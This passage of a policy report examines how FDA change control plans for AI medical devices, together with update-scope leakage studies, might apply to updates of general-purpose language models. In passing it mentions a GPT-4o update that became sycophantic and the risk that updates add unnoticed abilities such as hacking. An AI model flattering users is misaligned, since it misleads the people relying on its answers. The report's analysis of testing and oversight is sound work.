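| Patient monitor | Retrained model can also predict an emergency before it starts, and the maker wants to advertise this | Yes |
| Skin lesion software | Works on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera requirements | No |
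| Skin lesion software | New version for patients instead of healthcare providers | Yes |
| Ventilator software | Planned retraining, but the maker judged the results against a different reference standard | Yes |
| Feeding tube software | Same images now also used to detect a collapsed lung | Yes |

In the ventilator example, the plan included the change, but the maker still has to apply again because it did not follow the agreed method, even if the new model is better. If a maker departs from its plan and releases a significant change without authorisation, the FDA can go to court for an injunction or seize the devices. Changes to the plan itself generally need a new review too.

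### Fibresolve and the number of authorised plans

The FDA authorised Fibresolve, a machine learning device for diagnosing idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a disease that scars the lungs), together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker later used that plan to update the diagnostic model without a new application.

The plan specified which types of change were allowed and how to make them. The maker retrained and tuned the model, then tested it on a locked set of cases. No patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). The maker also had to confirm that the new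 version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for any patient subgroup it checked.

The fixed overall targets prevent a gradual decline across several updates. The subgroup check is weaker, because a maker that compares each version only with the previous one could let small losses accumulate for one group of patients.

Few AI devices have such plans. Of 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, including 15 in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The consultancy Innolitics found plans for three of the 27 AI devices authorised in April 2026 (*April 2026*, 2026). Patryk Dabek and colleagues, whose research is covered in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), called the low uptake a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. These figures include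 plans that makers may never use.

The public summaries of AI devices can also leave out the demographics of the people whose data the maker used. Fewer than half of the summaries from 2024 reported sex, race or ethnicity, and only 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. Without these details, outsiders can't judge whether an update's tests covered the patients who will depend on it.

### The case for agreeing update tests in advance

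A developer of a general-purpose model could adopt the same procedure. Before training an update, it would publish which behaviours it meant to change, which tests the update had to pass and which results it would release. It could then no longer drop a test because the result was bad, or choose an older model for comparison to make the update look better, as thezvi accused Google of doing with Gemini 4 Argon. Routine updates could also go out quickly, because the developer would not have to decide each time whether the change needed an addendum.

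Others have made related proposals. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommends that developers repeat a lightweight risk assessment before large updates and regularly, such as every three months. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes the FDA's plans and suggests the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as a voluntary template for any AI system. Under those rules, a changed system doesn't need a new conformity assessment if its maker specified the change in the initial assessment. This exemption is separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

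A plan that also specified the training method might have caught the GPT-4o update of April 2025. If the plan had listed the permitted reward signals, OpenAI would have needed a new review when it added user ratings, however good the test results were. A plan that listed only the tests OpenAI was using at the time would not have stopped the launch, because none of them covered sycophancy.

### Whether an update can stay within its declared scope

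The FDA's approach depends on a maker being able to change one thing and show that the rest still works. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested whether this holds for language models. In their method, a developer declares before training which inputs an update should affect, and publishes a hash of the declaration so that nobody can alter it later. The developer then runs the old and new models on the same requests. Any decision that changes outside the declared scope counts as leakage, even if the new answer is better.

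A limit on the total number of changed decisions would not work, because a useful update is supposed to change some of them:

total share changed = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

Here *m* is the share of requests inside the declared scope, *a* is the share of decisions that change inside it, and *b* is the leakage. For one update to a Qwen model, the declared scope covered 8.9% of requests, and 23.7% of the decisions inside it changed. Even with no leakage, the update would have changed 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit on total change would have rejected an update that did exactly what its developer intended.

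Usama and Qadir trained updates for models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. When they fine-tuned a model for one subject or policy with a common method that takes little computing power, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared scope. After a medical update to Qwen, accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 9.9% of non-medical decisions changed. A developer that reported only average accuracy would have shown the small improvement but not how many decisions had changed.

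Training the new model to also reproduce the old one's decisions on other prompts could reduce leakage considerably. Many of these updates could then meet a 5% leakage limit, which took between a few hundred and a few thousand requests to verify. However, one of two models lost part of a small gain in medical accuracy. A 5% limit is fairly loose for safety purposes, because a developer could meet it while changing one in twenty decisions outside the declared scope, and those changes might be concentrated in a sensitive subject. In one experiment, an edit looked narrow on average but completely changed the answers in one category.

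The method failed on open-ended chat, where no update met the limit. Even when the model was unchanged, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of its answers. A chatbot developer therefore can't use this method to certify that an update changed only what it was meant to change. The developer could still commit to limits on particular behaviours, such as the rate of sycophantic answers or compliance with harmful requests.

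### Open-ended uses and unlisted abilities

A medical device has an intended use, and its maker can measure how accurately it performs. But people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never listed, so there is no complete set of results that an update must preserve. New abilities are an even harder problem. In the FDA's example, the maker of the patient monitor notices that the retrained model can predict emergencies. A chatbot's developer might not notice a new hacking ability without testing for it, and users could benefit from it or misuse it even if the developer never advertised it.

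In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), these devices are harder to confine to an intended use because they can accept open-ended inputs and can change through new prompts or guardrails as well as new models.

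The FDA considers it impractical to test every conceivable input. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it is exploring an evaluation modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first undergo broad tests of medical knowledge, safety and communication. The maker would then confirm its performance under realistic conditions, for instance by running it alongside normal care or testing it with people acting as patients. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. If the FDA, which created change control plans, doubts that fixed tests are enough for a generative medical device, such tests are unlikely to be enough for a general chatbot.

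Tests for general-purpose models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI made its jailbreak test harder twice between November 2025 and March 2026. Under the FDA's approach, each change to the test method would probably have needed a new review, and developers might have kept using easy tests to avoid the delay. A plan for general-purpose models could solve part of this problem by letting developers add tests freely but requiring permission to remove them.

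Developers would also need someone to approve their plans. The FDA can reject a weak plan before a device goes on sale, but no US agency has that power over general-purpose models. OpenAI already decides which updates to evaluate fully, and it would still do so under a plan that it wrote and approved alone. A developer could make its plan enforceable in California by including it in its SB 53 framework, but it would then have the same reason to keep the plan vague as it has for the rest of the framework.

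A plan is most realistic for narrow, frequent changes, such as shorter answers or more efficient computation. The developer could list the permitted changes, compare every version with the last one that had a full system card, and rerun a fixed set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A new dangerous capability, a new tool or a much wider release would fall outside the plan and require a full assessment. Such a plan would have suited OpenAI's June 2025 snapshot of o4-mini, which was meant only to adjust the length of answers. A test for content flags might have caught the snapshot's side effect before deployment.

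### Plans for products built on someone else's model

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies that build products on language models set their own tests for model updates. Model developers don't provide a specification of behaviour to test against, so each company would write its own requirements and adopt an update only if it met them. The comparison with medical devices fits this proposal better than it fits a plan for the whole model, because a company's product often has a definite purpose and a measurable error rate. However, the proposal doesn't protect people who use the developer's own chatbot, and each company would test only the risks relevant to its product.

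Medical companies that build on someone else's model have a similar difficulty. A device maker can't keep to its own plan if the developer redirects a model name to a newer version, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would need a fixed snapshot, and enough notice before the developer retires it to test the replacement. The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea of master files, in which a foundation model's developer could give the agency information about its model (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device's maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. Monitoring might have to cover the foundation model as well as the device (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).
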